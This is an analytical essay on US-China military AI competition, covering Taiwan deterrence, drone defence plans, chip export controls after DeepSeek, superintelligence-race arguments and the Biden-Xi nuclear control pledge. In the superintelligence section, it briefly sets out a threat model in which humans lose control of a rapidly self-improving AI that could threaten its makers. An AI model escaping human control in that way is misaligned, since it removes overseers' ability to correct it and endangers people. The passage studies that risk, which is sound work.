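If American and Chinese drones ever fight each other, it will most likely be over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Taiwan is also the hardest case for the view that the rivalry is a security dilemma, because the two governments want different things there and each already knows fairly well what the other wants.

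### What each government wants

The Chinese Communist Party has regarded Taiwan as part of China since 1949 and is prepared to use "non-peaceful means" to unify with it. According to Brookings (2026), the party has always seen the issue as a matter of sovereignty and its own legitimacy. American reasons for supporting Taiwan have shifted over the decades among the island's location, symbolic value, economy and democracy. Washington takes no official position on Taiwan's final status but rejects the use of force to settle it. In Taiwan, support for unification is not growing, and few people want to declare independence if that would start a war.

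Suppose Beijing knew for certain that Washington had no plan to use Taiwan as a base against the mainland, and Washington knew for certain that Beijing wanted nothing beyond Taiwan. Both would be relieved, but Beijing would still want to be able to take the island, and Washington would still want to be able to prevent it. In *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), the political scientist Charles Glaser concludes that Taiwan is, strictly speaking, a dispute over the status quo and over acceptable ways of resolving it.

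Reassurance can still reduce the fear. Xinhua's *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026) reports that President Trump told Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". That eases Beijing's worry about losing the island for good, but does not bring Beijing closer to governing it.

### The case for the deterrence model

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China's aims drive the competition. Dodge and Hochberg contend that the two countries want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means of shaping the outcome. They describe China as a revisionist state that is planning to invade Taiwan, and criticise the Trump administration's strategies for playing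 this down. They also dismiss the 2026 defence strategy's hope of a "decent peace", arguing that Washington cannot choose peace on Beijing's behalf.

China has called for international rules on AI, and Dodge and Hochberg suggest two reasons. First, they say, Beijing intends to cheat. American companies and agencies would largely obey a treaty because the law would require it, while the Communist Party could make sure that Chinese ones did not. Second, China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if rules slow everyone else while it speeds up. They argue that inspectors could not prevent this, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email campaign. They advise Washington to deny China the inputs it needs and to move as fast as possible.

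The argument about inspection is strong, and the American commission of 2021 made a similar one about autonomous weapons. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write most of the section that contains it.) Their argument about motives is weaker. A frightened state that had fallen behind would also want rules that slowed the leader, so China's support for such rules fits either model. A limit on capabilities could also preserve the American lead if both sides respected it, so much of the danger they describe depends on Chinese cheating. As evidence that China would cheat, they cite its record in trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. But by their own account, the other powers knew what Germany was doing and lacked the will to respond, so the German case shows a failure of enforcement as much as a weakness of treaties.

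A narrower version of the case concerns Taiwan alone. In *Scared Strait*, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) argue that Xi's intention to control the island is unmistakable, so reassurance has no misunderstanding to correct. In the full exchange, *How Should America Deter China From Attacking Taiwan?* (2024), they add that decades of engagement failed to calm Beijing and helped China become a military power. They concede that China and the United States may be caught in a vicious cycle, but they object to saying the same of China and Taiwan.

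### A Chinese version of the objection

Some Chinese scholars also find the term "security dilemma" inadequate. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, a June article for China-US Focus, Qi (2026) of Peking University writes that the predicament "is not simply a 'security dilemma'" and could do more harm than one. Qi argues that both sides hope to use new technology to change the status quo in their own favour, not merely to preserve it.

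Qi does not specify the changes or mention Taiwan, but the argument is useful there because whether a state is revisionist depends on the baseline. China is the side seeking change if the baseline is who governs the island today. Chinese officials start from the claim that Taiwan is already part of their country, so they see preventing its independence as protecting their own territory. Each government can therefore sincerely say it is defending the status quo.

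Qi also believes that conflicting aims drive the competition, but Qi's advice is nearly the opposite of Dodge and Hochberg's. Qi warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might therefore feel it had to use them early. This danger would exist even if one or both sides had aggressive aims, so Qi wants the two militaries to talk while they compete.

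### Fear on top of ambition

Charles Glaser answers the deterrence model by arguing that a state can be both afraid and "greedy", meaning that it wants more than security. He considers this likely for China. Such a state will never be content with the status quo, but it is also more likely to act aggressively when it feels threatened. Its rival may blame all of that behaviour on greed, even when some of it comes from fear. China made the same mistake about the United States when the Obama administration decided to shift forces to East Asia. China thought the United States already had enough forces there for its stated purposes, so it read the extra ones as hostile.

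Several other scholars also see roles for both fear and conflicting aims. In *Racing toward Tragedy?* (2014), Liff and Ikenberry wrote that security dilemmas and specific territorial disputes were each contributing to military competition in Asia. In *Taiwan and the Danger of a Sino-American War* (2024), Chan argues that opposing strategic interests and security concerns matter more in the Taiwan dispute than clashing values such as democracy and national reunification.

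The practical question is whether a government that wants Taiwan can be made less likely to attack by reassuring it. Suppose Beijing is deciding whether to invade. Let q be the chance that an invasion would succeed, V the value of gaining the island and C the cost of the war. If Beijing waits instead, let r be the chance that Taiwan slips away for good and D the damage that this would do. Invading is worth qV − C and waiting is worth −rD, so Beijing prefers to invade when

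qV + rD > C

V represents Beijing's ambition and r its fear of losing Taiwan. Perfect knowledge of American and Taiwanese intentions might bring r close to zero, but V would remain. Suppose, using invented values, that V is 100, C is 60 and D is 50, and that an invasion has an even chance of success. If r is zero, the left side is 50, which is less than 60, so invading is not worth it. If r rises to 0.3, the left side becomes 65 and Beijing prefers to invade, although it wants the island no more than before.

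If Taiwan buys weapons that cut the chance of a successful invasion to 0.4, the left side falls to 55 and deterrence works again. But if the same purchase convinces Beijing that Taiwan is preparing to declare independence behind a stronger defence, r might rise to 0.5, bringing the left side back to 65. A purely defensive purchase could therefore fail to deter, though this is far from certain, because weapons that also make the war costlier would raise C.

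*Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (Bonnie Glaser, Weiss and Christensen, 2023) recommended arming Taiwan while reassuring Beijing, which would lower both q and r. Kuo and colleagues were replying to this paper. Glaser, Weiss and Christensen answered that even states that threaten to change the status quo by force "can attack out of fear". Both groups want stronger Taiwanese defences, but they disagree about whether assurances reduce r or merely convince Beijing that threats work.

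Charles Glaser thinks Washington has only bad options. It can strengthen Taiwan and the US commitment to the island, which threatens what China sees as a vital interest, or it can drop the commitment and perhaps invite an invasion. His book *Retrench, Defend, Compete* (2025) recommends ending the commitment. That would remove the main cause of a possible US-China war, but Taiwan would bear much of the risk.

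### Checking the predictions

The two models predict different behaviour, at least in their simple forms.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| One side shows restraint | The other relaxes | The other presses for more |
| One side is weak | The other has less to fear and slows down | The other sees an opening and pushes |
| Timing of programmes | They follow the rival's moves | They follow the state's own goals |

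Washington's decision to hold back a $14 billion package of missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons for Taiwan in 2026 was a partial test of restraint. Trump was still undecided about the package after meeting Xi in Beijing in May (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays*). It was still on hold in November, when *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Trump had called it a possible "negotiating chip".

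Ho and Morris (2026), of the Asia Society, found that Chinese military flights near Taiwan fell by 51 per cent, from 3,603 between 1 January and 19 August 2025 to 1,763 in the same period of 2026. The decline began too early for the arms delay to explain it, although it resembles what the spiral model predicts. October 2025 already had the fewest flights of any month that year. In December the State Department announced a separate $11 billion arms package, and Chinese flights surged for two days at the end of the month before returning to a low level.

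The remaining flights were no less intrusive. In both years, about 71 per cent of flights crossed the midline of the strait or entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where the island's military tracks approaching aircraft. Total activity, which includes ships, fell by only 30 per cent. *In The Summit's Shadow* (Connell and Walberg, 2026) reports no flights on 14 and 15 May, during the Beijing summit, but large patrols later that month. Beijing can evidently cut flights for a few days when it suits its diplomacy. Flights rose again to 255 in September, still 43 per cent below the previous September, according to *Surge Before the Summit* (Connell, 2026). The Taiwan Security Monitor (2026) counted 66 coast guard incursions by the end of October.

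Analysts have offered many other reasons for the drop. Bloomberg's *China Sends Fewer Flights Near Taiwan in Sign of Training Shift* (2026) suggests that the PLA has changed what it trains for. Space War lists military purges, the war in the Middle East, Trump's planned visit and China's annual political meetings. Brian Hart of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote on X that flights fall around those meetings every year, but Domino Theory's *The Mysterious Dip in China's Military Flights Around Taiwan* found that most experts thought something more unusual was happening.

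The arms delay therefore did not cause the increase in flights that a crude deterrence model would predict, but there is no good evidence that it reduced them. Xi kept pressing Washington to curtail arms sales, which fits the deterrence model. A package held back as a bargaining chip is also a poor test of reassurance, because Beijing knows that Trump could approve it at any time.

The longer record on weakness favours the deterrence model. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, describes how Taiwan's defence budgets fell from their Cold War levels and its forces shrank while China built the world's largest navy. Taiwan's weakness did not persuade Beijing to stop. A defender of the spiral model can reply that China was arming against the United States, which was never weak. But many of the ships and landing forces China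 has bought are suited to crossing the strait, and they would be less useful if China worried only about an American attack on the mainland.

The timing of China's military programmes suggests that both aims and fear play a part. China has spent three decades building forces that could take Taiwan, and Xi wants them ready by 2027. *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, a report for the US Naval War College (Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, 2026), describes an August 2025 exercise opposite Taiwan that simulated an invasion with unusual scale and realism. Such forces take too long to build to be a response to one American announcement, so China's aims may explain why it wants them. But Zeng found that Chinese military interest in AI rose after American moves and the success of AlphaGo, so fear of American technology helps explain why China wants these forces to use AI.

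### Drones in the strait

American and Taiwanese planners hope AI will make a Chinese invasion fail. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". Swarms of drones would delay the invasion fleet and buy time for other forces to arrive.

Pettyjohn and Campbell adapt the idea for Taiwan to carry out alone. From 80 to 40 kilometres offshore, long-range drones, missiles, robot boats and underwater vehicles would attack the fleet. Between 40 and 5 kilometres, where large ships stop to launch smaller landing craft, Taiwan would use mines and medium-range drones. Over the last 5 kilometres, which take about ten minutes to cross, soldiers would use small drones and rockets against craft they could see. Any troops that reached the beach would face mined exits and more drones overhead.

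Much of this depends on autonomy, because the PLA would jam satellite navigation and radio links. Small drones would keep flying towards a chosen target after losing contact with the operator. Farther out, the weapons would attack any ship they met. This would spare Taiwan from tracking individual ships in a battle, but it would also put cargo ships with no part in the invasion at risk.

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, while the drones alone would hit only two or three. China has more than 140 major warships, so Taiwan would need seven equally successful raids, using 700 drones and 350 missiles, to damage about 70 ships, half that number. The task may be easier than this, since each raid would use up Chinese interceptors and damage to the first wave matters most. By one estimate, China's navy can land 19,000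 troops in a single trip, compared with the 156,000 the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy, so its ships would have to make many trips.

Geography also helps the defender. War on the Rocks cites the 170-kilometre strait, the few beaches suitable for landing, and the mountains and cities behind them. Two war games conducted before Paparo announced the plan also favoured the defender. In one, reported by Taipei Times (2023), the invasion failed after two weeks and China lost 156 warships. The other, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2023), found that Taiwan could hold out if its own troops resisted, though the United States and Japan would lose dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

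More recent analysts think drones improve these odds but doubt they are enough. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (2026) judges that drone-guided artillery, which has done much to stop large attacks in Ukraine, would probably be insufficient against the PLA. *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow* (Ajirotutu, 2024) reports that Paparo himself later said drones would contribute to the outcome but not decide it.

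Cheap drones help whichever side can wait while the other crosses open water. In an invasion that side is Taiwan, but in a blockade it would be China, because ships would have to cross to bring Taiwan food and fuel. Freymann argues in *Defending Taiwan* that the most dangerous scenario is a quarantine meant to make Taiwan give in without a shot, which drones that sink landing craft would do little to prevent. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) examines a blockade enforced by autonomous weapons that fire on anything that comes too close. Such a blockade is most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the other side knows they will. Sacks treats the blockading state as the defender, but China could impose the same kind of blockade on Taiwan.

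China also has drones for an assault. Ajirotutu describes robot "wolves" that could help Chinese troops fight in Taiwanese cities, and a 420-ton robot ship, displayed at a 2024 air show, that could clear small vessels from an invasion route. Du Wenlong, a former PLA officer, mocked the American plan, saying China makes 75 per cent of the world's drone components.

Sacks argues that secrecy prevents each side from telling whether the other's autonomous weapons are for attack or defence, and that this creates the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds. This argument is too pessimistic about some of the weapons Taiwan needs, because range is easier to judge than software. A drone with a range of 100 kilometres cannot reach the mainland from Taiwan. The long-range drones in Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan can travel at least 300 kilometres and the robot boats 750, so they could also attack Chinese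 ports. American drones would need long ranges too unless Washington stationed troops on the island. A defence built mainly from short-range Taiwanese drones would therefore be the easiest to recognise as defensive.

Beijing does not see the idea that way. Zhang (2024), in *'Hellscape' remarks send 'dangerous signal'*, quotes the Chinese government's claim that Washington's real intention is to destroy Taiwan. A spokesperson repeated the charge the following year in Global Times' *US hype of 'hellscape' exposes malicious intent of anti-China forces* (2025). Both statements are propaganda, and the word "hellscape" made them easy to write. But Charles Glaser's argument suggests that a milder name would not have helped much. Even a purely defensive weapon reduces China's ability to coerce or invade Taiwan, and Beijing counts that ability as part of its security. Drones could lower the chance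 that an invasion succeeds, and so make war less likely, while leaving Beijing as hostile as before.

Taiwan is also far from having such a defence. *Taiwan Building Drones to Repel Any Future Chinese Invasion* (Buckley and Chang Chien, 2026) reports that Taiwan is building fleets of drones and attack boats. Pettyjohn and Campbell put its capacity at 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, against a target of 180,000 a year by 2028. If Taiwan meets the target, an invasion will become harder each year. A Chinese government that had already decided to invade would then have a reason to do it early.

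## Chip export controls and DeepSeek

The same AI chip can be used in a hospital, a video app or a missile laboratory. In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales of these chips to all of China, arguing that they strengthen the PLA. A little over two years later, DeepSeek's chatbot alarmed Washington much as an American chatbot had alarmed Beijing, though neither was a military product.

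### What Washington barred in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department, announced the controls on 7 October and summarised them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, computers that contain them, or parts for a supercomputer. The controls also covered the machines that make advanced chips, so that China could not produce the chips itself. Americans needed a licence to help Chinese factories make them.

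In the full rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau wrote that it would presume most applications for the chips should be denied. Its reasons were mainly military. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, the surveillance of Chinese citizens, and China's aim, announced in the State Council's 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030.

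The bureau also quoted the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of April 2021. This is evidence for the thesis, but the quoted passages are about China's nuclear missiles and do not mention AI. The bureau may also have added them to support a decision officials had already made for other reasons.

One of those reasons was to stay ahead. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that the bureau linked the controls to a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, about the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Unlike denying the PLA particular weapons, that aim has no clear limit, so a Chinese official who read the speech had good reason to expect more controls.

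When a journalist asked about the controls the next day, Beijing's spokesperson Mao Ning did not address the military argument. She said Washington was abusing the controls to "maintain its sci-tech hegemony" and could not hold back China's development. The rest of her reply was about fair competition, trade rules and supply chains (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*).

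### When civilian firms look military

Military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology between China's civilian economy and its armed forces, explains much of this disagreement. Earlier American rules against helping foreign weapons programmes generally applied only to people who knew they were helping. The bureau argued that fusion made such help harder to recognise, so it began to require licences even when nobody could establish the final use.

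A hypothetical example shows how this leads to very broad controls. Suppose Chinese buyers place 1,000 orders for a chip, 50 of which would end up serving the PLA. If checks on buyers catch 45 of the 50, only 5 get through, and a list of forbidden buyers works well. If military-civil fusion hides the connections and the checks catch only 20, then 30 get through. Washington can stop those 30 by refusing all 1,000 orders, but that also blocks 950 civilian orders. Officials on both sides can then be sincere when the Americans say the policy is aimed at the 50 military orders and the Chinese call it an attack on the 950 civilian ones.

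Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, develops a theory of this problem. Kot takes Jervis's question of how easily outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and applies it to civilian and military technology, arguing that the answer depends on the country as well as the technology. The same chip looks more threatening in a country where private companies find it hard to refuse the state, or where civilian and military industries are closely linked.

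Kot uses process tracing, which follows a case through time and looks for evidence of each link in a proposed causal chain. From the 1990s, the United States generally approved dual-use exports to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the PLA. As Xi drew more of Chinese society into national security work, American officials found it harder to tell civilian buyers from military ones, and they eventually moved from controls on particular buyers to limits on the whole country. Kot concludes that as the civilian and military sectors looked less separable, China's technology seemed more threatening to Washington and the controls tightened.

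Kot's evidence includes the growth of the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Kot charts the Chinese entries from 1997 and measures their increase between May 2019 and March 2025. Some of this growth is visible in the October 2022 rule, which tightened the controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. Washington had added four of them in 2015 over supercomputers it linked to nuclear weapons work, five in 2019 over high-performance computing with military ties, and seven in April 2021 over their support for the PLA and its weapons programmes. But the list only works if officials can identify the buyers that matter, and by 2022 they were no longer confident that they could.

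Kot persuasively describes how American officials reason, but the account is weaker as proof of cause because, as Kot acknowledges, it rests on a single case. Officials who already feared China over Taiwan would also have been quicker to suspect its companies of military ties. Kot warns against contrasting a free-market America too neatly with a state-run China. The Pentagon buys drones, cloud computing and AI from commercial firms, so a Chinese analyst could find American civilian technology just as hard to separate from military technology.

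### ChatGPT alarms Beijing, DeepSeek alarms Washington

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the chip controls, and this commercial product, rather than an American threat report, set off a reaction in China. Chinese leaders grew anxious, and Zeng notes that the government responded by promoting generative AI as well as regulating it. Rules that took effect in August 2023 required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Meanwhile, according to Kot, Chinese technology companies poured resources into their own models.

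DeepSeek was one of the new Chinese developers, founded in 2023 by the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call. Zeng argues that Americans were now the ones anxious about their rival's progress, and that this intensified the competition.

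DeepSeek added to the shock by training the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the 2022 limits. Those limits applied to chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, so the H800 kept most of the calculating speed but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek wrote software to work around the slower connections. Washington tightened the limits to cover the H800 in October 2023, after Chinese companies had bought large numbers of them. R1 was therefore evidence that the first version of the controls had a loophole, but it gave little indication of whether the tighter version would work.

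Some American measures came too early to be responses to DeepSeek, though they look like it. On 15 January 2025, five days before DeepSeek released R1, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that widened the chip controls and added controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. Trump's order on American leadership in AI came on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell.

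The clearer reactions came later. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces. In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing, and said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In April a House committee on competition with China called DeepSeek a threat to national security in a published report. The administration also halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for China after the H800.

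In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) treats statements like those from Vance and OpenAI as expressions of a wider belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. Companies that want less regulation benefit from this belief whether or not China is dangerous, so their warnings are poor evidence about DeepSeek. But alarm about a rival can shape domestic lawmaking. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though it did not become law. Supporters argued that without the ban, the United States would lose an AI arms race to China.

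### From the Action Plan to the licences of 2026

The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan called for faster AI adoption at the Pentagon, stricter enforcement of the chip controls, ways to check where exported chips are, and new controls on parts for chip-making machines. It also called for the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, treating the models' answers as a security concern.

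The administration then loosened the controls. In August it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

Chinese countermeasures probably contributed to the change. In 2023 Beijing began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. In September 2025 Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electric motors and guided weapons. Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of October, and each government suspended its latest measure for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the American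 suspension in November. Although it concerned trade rather than weapons, this exchange is one of the clearest cases of action and reaction in the rivalry.

In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse to license the H200 and comparable chips, and began to judge each application separately. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to show that American customers will not have to wait, that China will receive at most half as many of the chips as American customers, and that the buyer will screen remote users. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and military buyers remain barred. The new ceiling on processing performance is more than four times the 2022 threshold for controls. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog about regulation, reports that in February the bureau sent a rule called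 "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review. The bureau had earlier said that this rule would withdraw parts of the January 2025 rule.

By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved sales of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) attributes these figures to a congressional report. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

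Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some of the approved buyers joined the list only after receiving their licences. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had also pressed staff to speed up the approvals. He sometimes did this over the objections of other agencies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. The Pentagon was therefore describing these companies as military while the Commerce Department was clearing their orders, and officials who wanted the sales to go ahead evidently did not feel bound by the Pentagon's label.

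Deliveries of the chips were negligible at first. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) attributed this to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing. Sales then picked up briefly. On 18 November, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter but had now stopped shipping them.

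Two days earlier the bureau had targeted Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Under its new rule, foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their end users, and exporters need further licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing. By 20 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

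China's complaint had hardly changed since 2022. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

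### Slower, more self-sufficient, or both

Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips than they could get. Their suppliers sought licences for 3.4 million chips, which they would not have done if Chinese factories could easily have provided equivalents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. The controls have therefore probably limited how much computing Chinese companies can use to train models and run them for customers.

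The export controls did not stop Chinese models from improving. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in the thirteen months to early 2025. Some of that progress relied on H800s and other chips that companies had bought before the rules tightened, so it does not prove that the later controls were useless. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones. China might have caught up without the controls, but nobody can test this.

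There is much less evidence that the controls slowed Chinese military AI, which was their stated purpose. Training a large language model takes thousands of advanced chips, but a drone can recognise targets with a small commercial module. The PLA also needs far fewer chips than Tencent, and probably gets first claim on any that China makes or smuggles in. More Nvidia chips would not have solved the problems with data, sensors and testing that Bresnick found. The controls may matter more if armed forces come to depend on large models for planning and intelligence.

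China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 export controls. It set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and a second of about 204 billion in 2019. The largest increase came after the controls, with a third fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024. In August 2023 Huawei surprised American officials by selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

Beijing's scrutiny of H200 purchases is better evidence of a change in priorities. A government that only wanted as much computing power as possible, as soon as possible, would have welcomed every licensed chip. Chinese officials seem to have decided that relying on a supplier Washington could cut off was more dangerous than a temporary shortage. The spiral model predicts this sort of response, in which one side's precaution convinces the other that it must depend only on itself.

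The controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese AI overall and strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency. Restricting chips gave Chinese companies a reason to build their own, but restricting chip-making machines made that harder, so how fast the drive succeeds depends largely on the machine controls. The bureau wrote in 2022 that China's ability to produce advanced chips at home would itself harm American interests. When Washington relaxes the limits on chips but keeps those on machines, it eases China's shortage without making China self-sufficient.

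### The argument about superintelligence

Delaying China by a few months matters most to people who think AI will soon far surpass human ability and let the first country to build it dominate the rest. In September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that racing to build it would therefore be self-defeating. If the United States were about to gain this advantage, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyber attacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it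 could win the race itself. In the last case, an American victory would be far from certain.

If the premise is true, accidents also become more dangerous. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve so suddenly that a rival had no time to catch up or intervene. Katzke and Futerman point out that people would also be most likely to lose control of the system during such rapid improvement. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, they would hold more power than democratic checks could restrain.

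Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race, as in the first version of the payoff example. Inspections could therefore solve the problem by showing each side that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think inspections would work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy.

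This is the weakest part of their case. Commercial companies train the most powerful models, often in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre but would find it harder to tell what they were being used to train. The US government does not clearly separate civilian from military use either. According to Xinhua, the November 2026 rule on rented chips was about access to "American super intelligence technology", although the same chips run everyday business software. If Kot is right that fusion makes Chinese companies especially opaque, American officials would be slow to trust an inspector's report that a Chinese project was purely civilian.

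*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, makes an argument that depends less on a single decisive moment. It warns that the United States could start a race and lose it, that a race could lead to war, and that people could lose control of AI. War could come from a mistake, because AI is hard to count and each side might overestimate its chances. A government that feared for its nuclear forces might act hastily in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. The paper acknowledges that some analysts expect countermeasures to protect nuclear forces, or spies to erode any lead. If those analysts are right, a race is less likely to cause a preventive war, but there is also less to gain from winning it.

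Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet. Public Chinese policy supports their view, since the 2017 plan was mostly about ordinary civilian uses. DeepSeek, however, openly aims to build artificial general intelligence, and American officials who see little difference between Chinese companies and the Chinese state may mistake one company's aim for state policy. If Beijing is not yet racing, an American crash programme like the one a congressional commission proposed in 2024 could persuade it to start.

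Prasad and Welch argue in *AI Race* that a lead in AI is worth seeking even if the race has no finish line. They compare it to the naval race between Britain and Germany, in which neither side could win for good but each feared falling behind. They say AI could speed up economic growth, and that large economies win long wars, as the Allies did in the Second World War by converting car factories to make tanks and aircraft. They add that a temporary loss of the American lead could tempt Xi to attack Taiwan before the United States recovered.

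This argument holds even if China is not pursuing superintelligence, and a government can act on it without a crash programme. Prasad and Welch accept that overwhelming safety concerns would change their advice. But in a race without a finish line, the United States must defend its lead indefinitely, and Abiri's figures suggest that a lead can shrink quickly.

Their historical examples also suggest a risk of export controls. They note that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to become more dependent on America, and therefore weaker, the longer they waited. A lasting American lead in computing could put Chinese leaders in a similar position. If they believed chip controls would leave China further behind every year, they might decide that any war over Taiwan should come soon.

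## Promises of human control: nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a single sentence affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the best known of the promises Washington and Beijing have made about how they will use military AI, but neither government can check that the other is keeping it.

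### The road to Lima

The United States had already made a wider promise on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A matching Chinese promise would have required no new commitment from the United States, and American officials hoped for one when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023.

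Days before Biden and Xi met, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that the promise would cover drones as well as nuclear warheads. Experts told Breaking Defense that nuclear command was the ideal place to start, since "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI out of it. The two leaders announced no pledge on either. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* called the American hopes too ambitious for two governments that had hardly discussed military AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was left to pursue the nuclear question with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

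The first official talks on AI followed in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings and Tsinghua University have also held an unofficial (Track II) dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Its participants are scholars and former officials from both countries, including Xiao. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation supports the dialogue, said at Brookings (2025) that it grew out of concern about an "untrammeled arms race".

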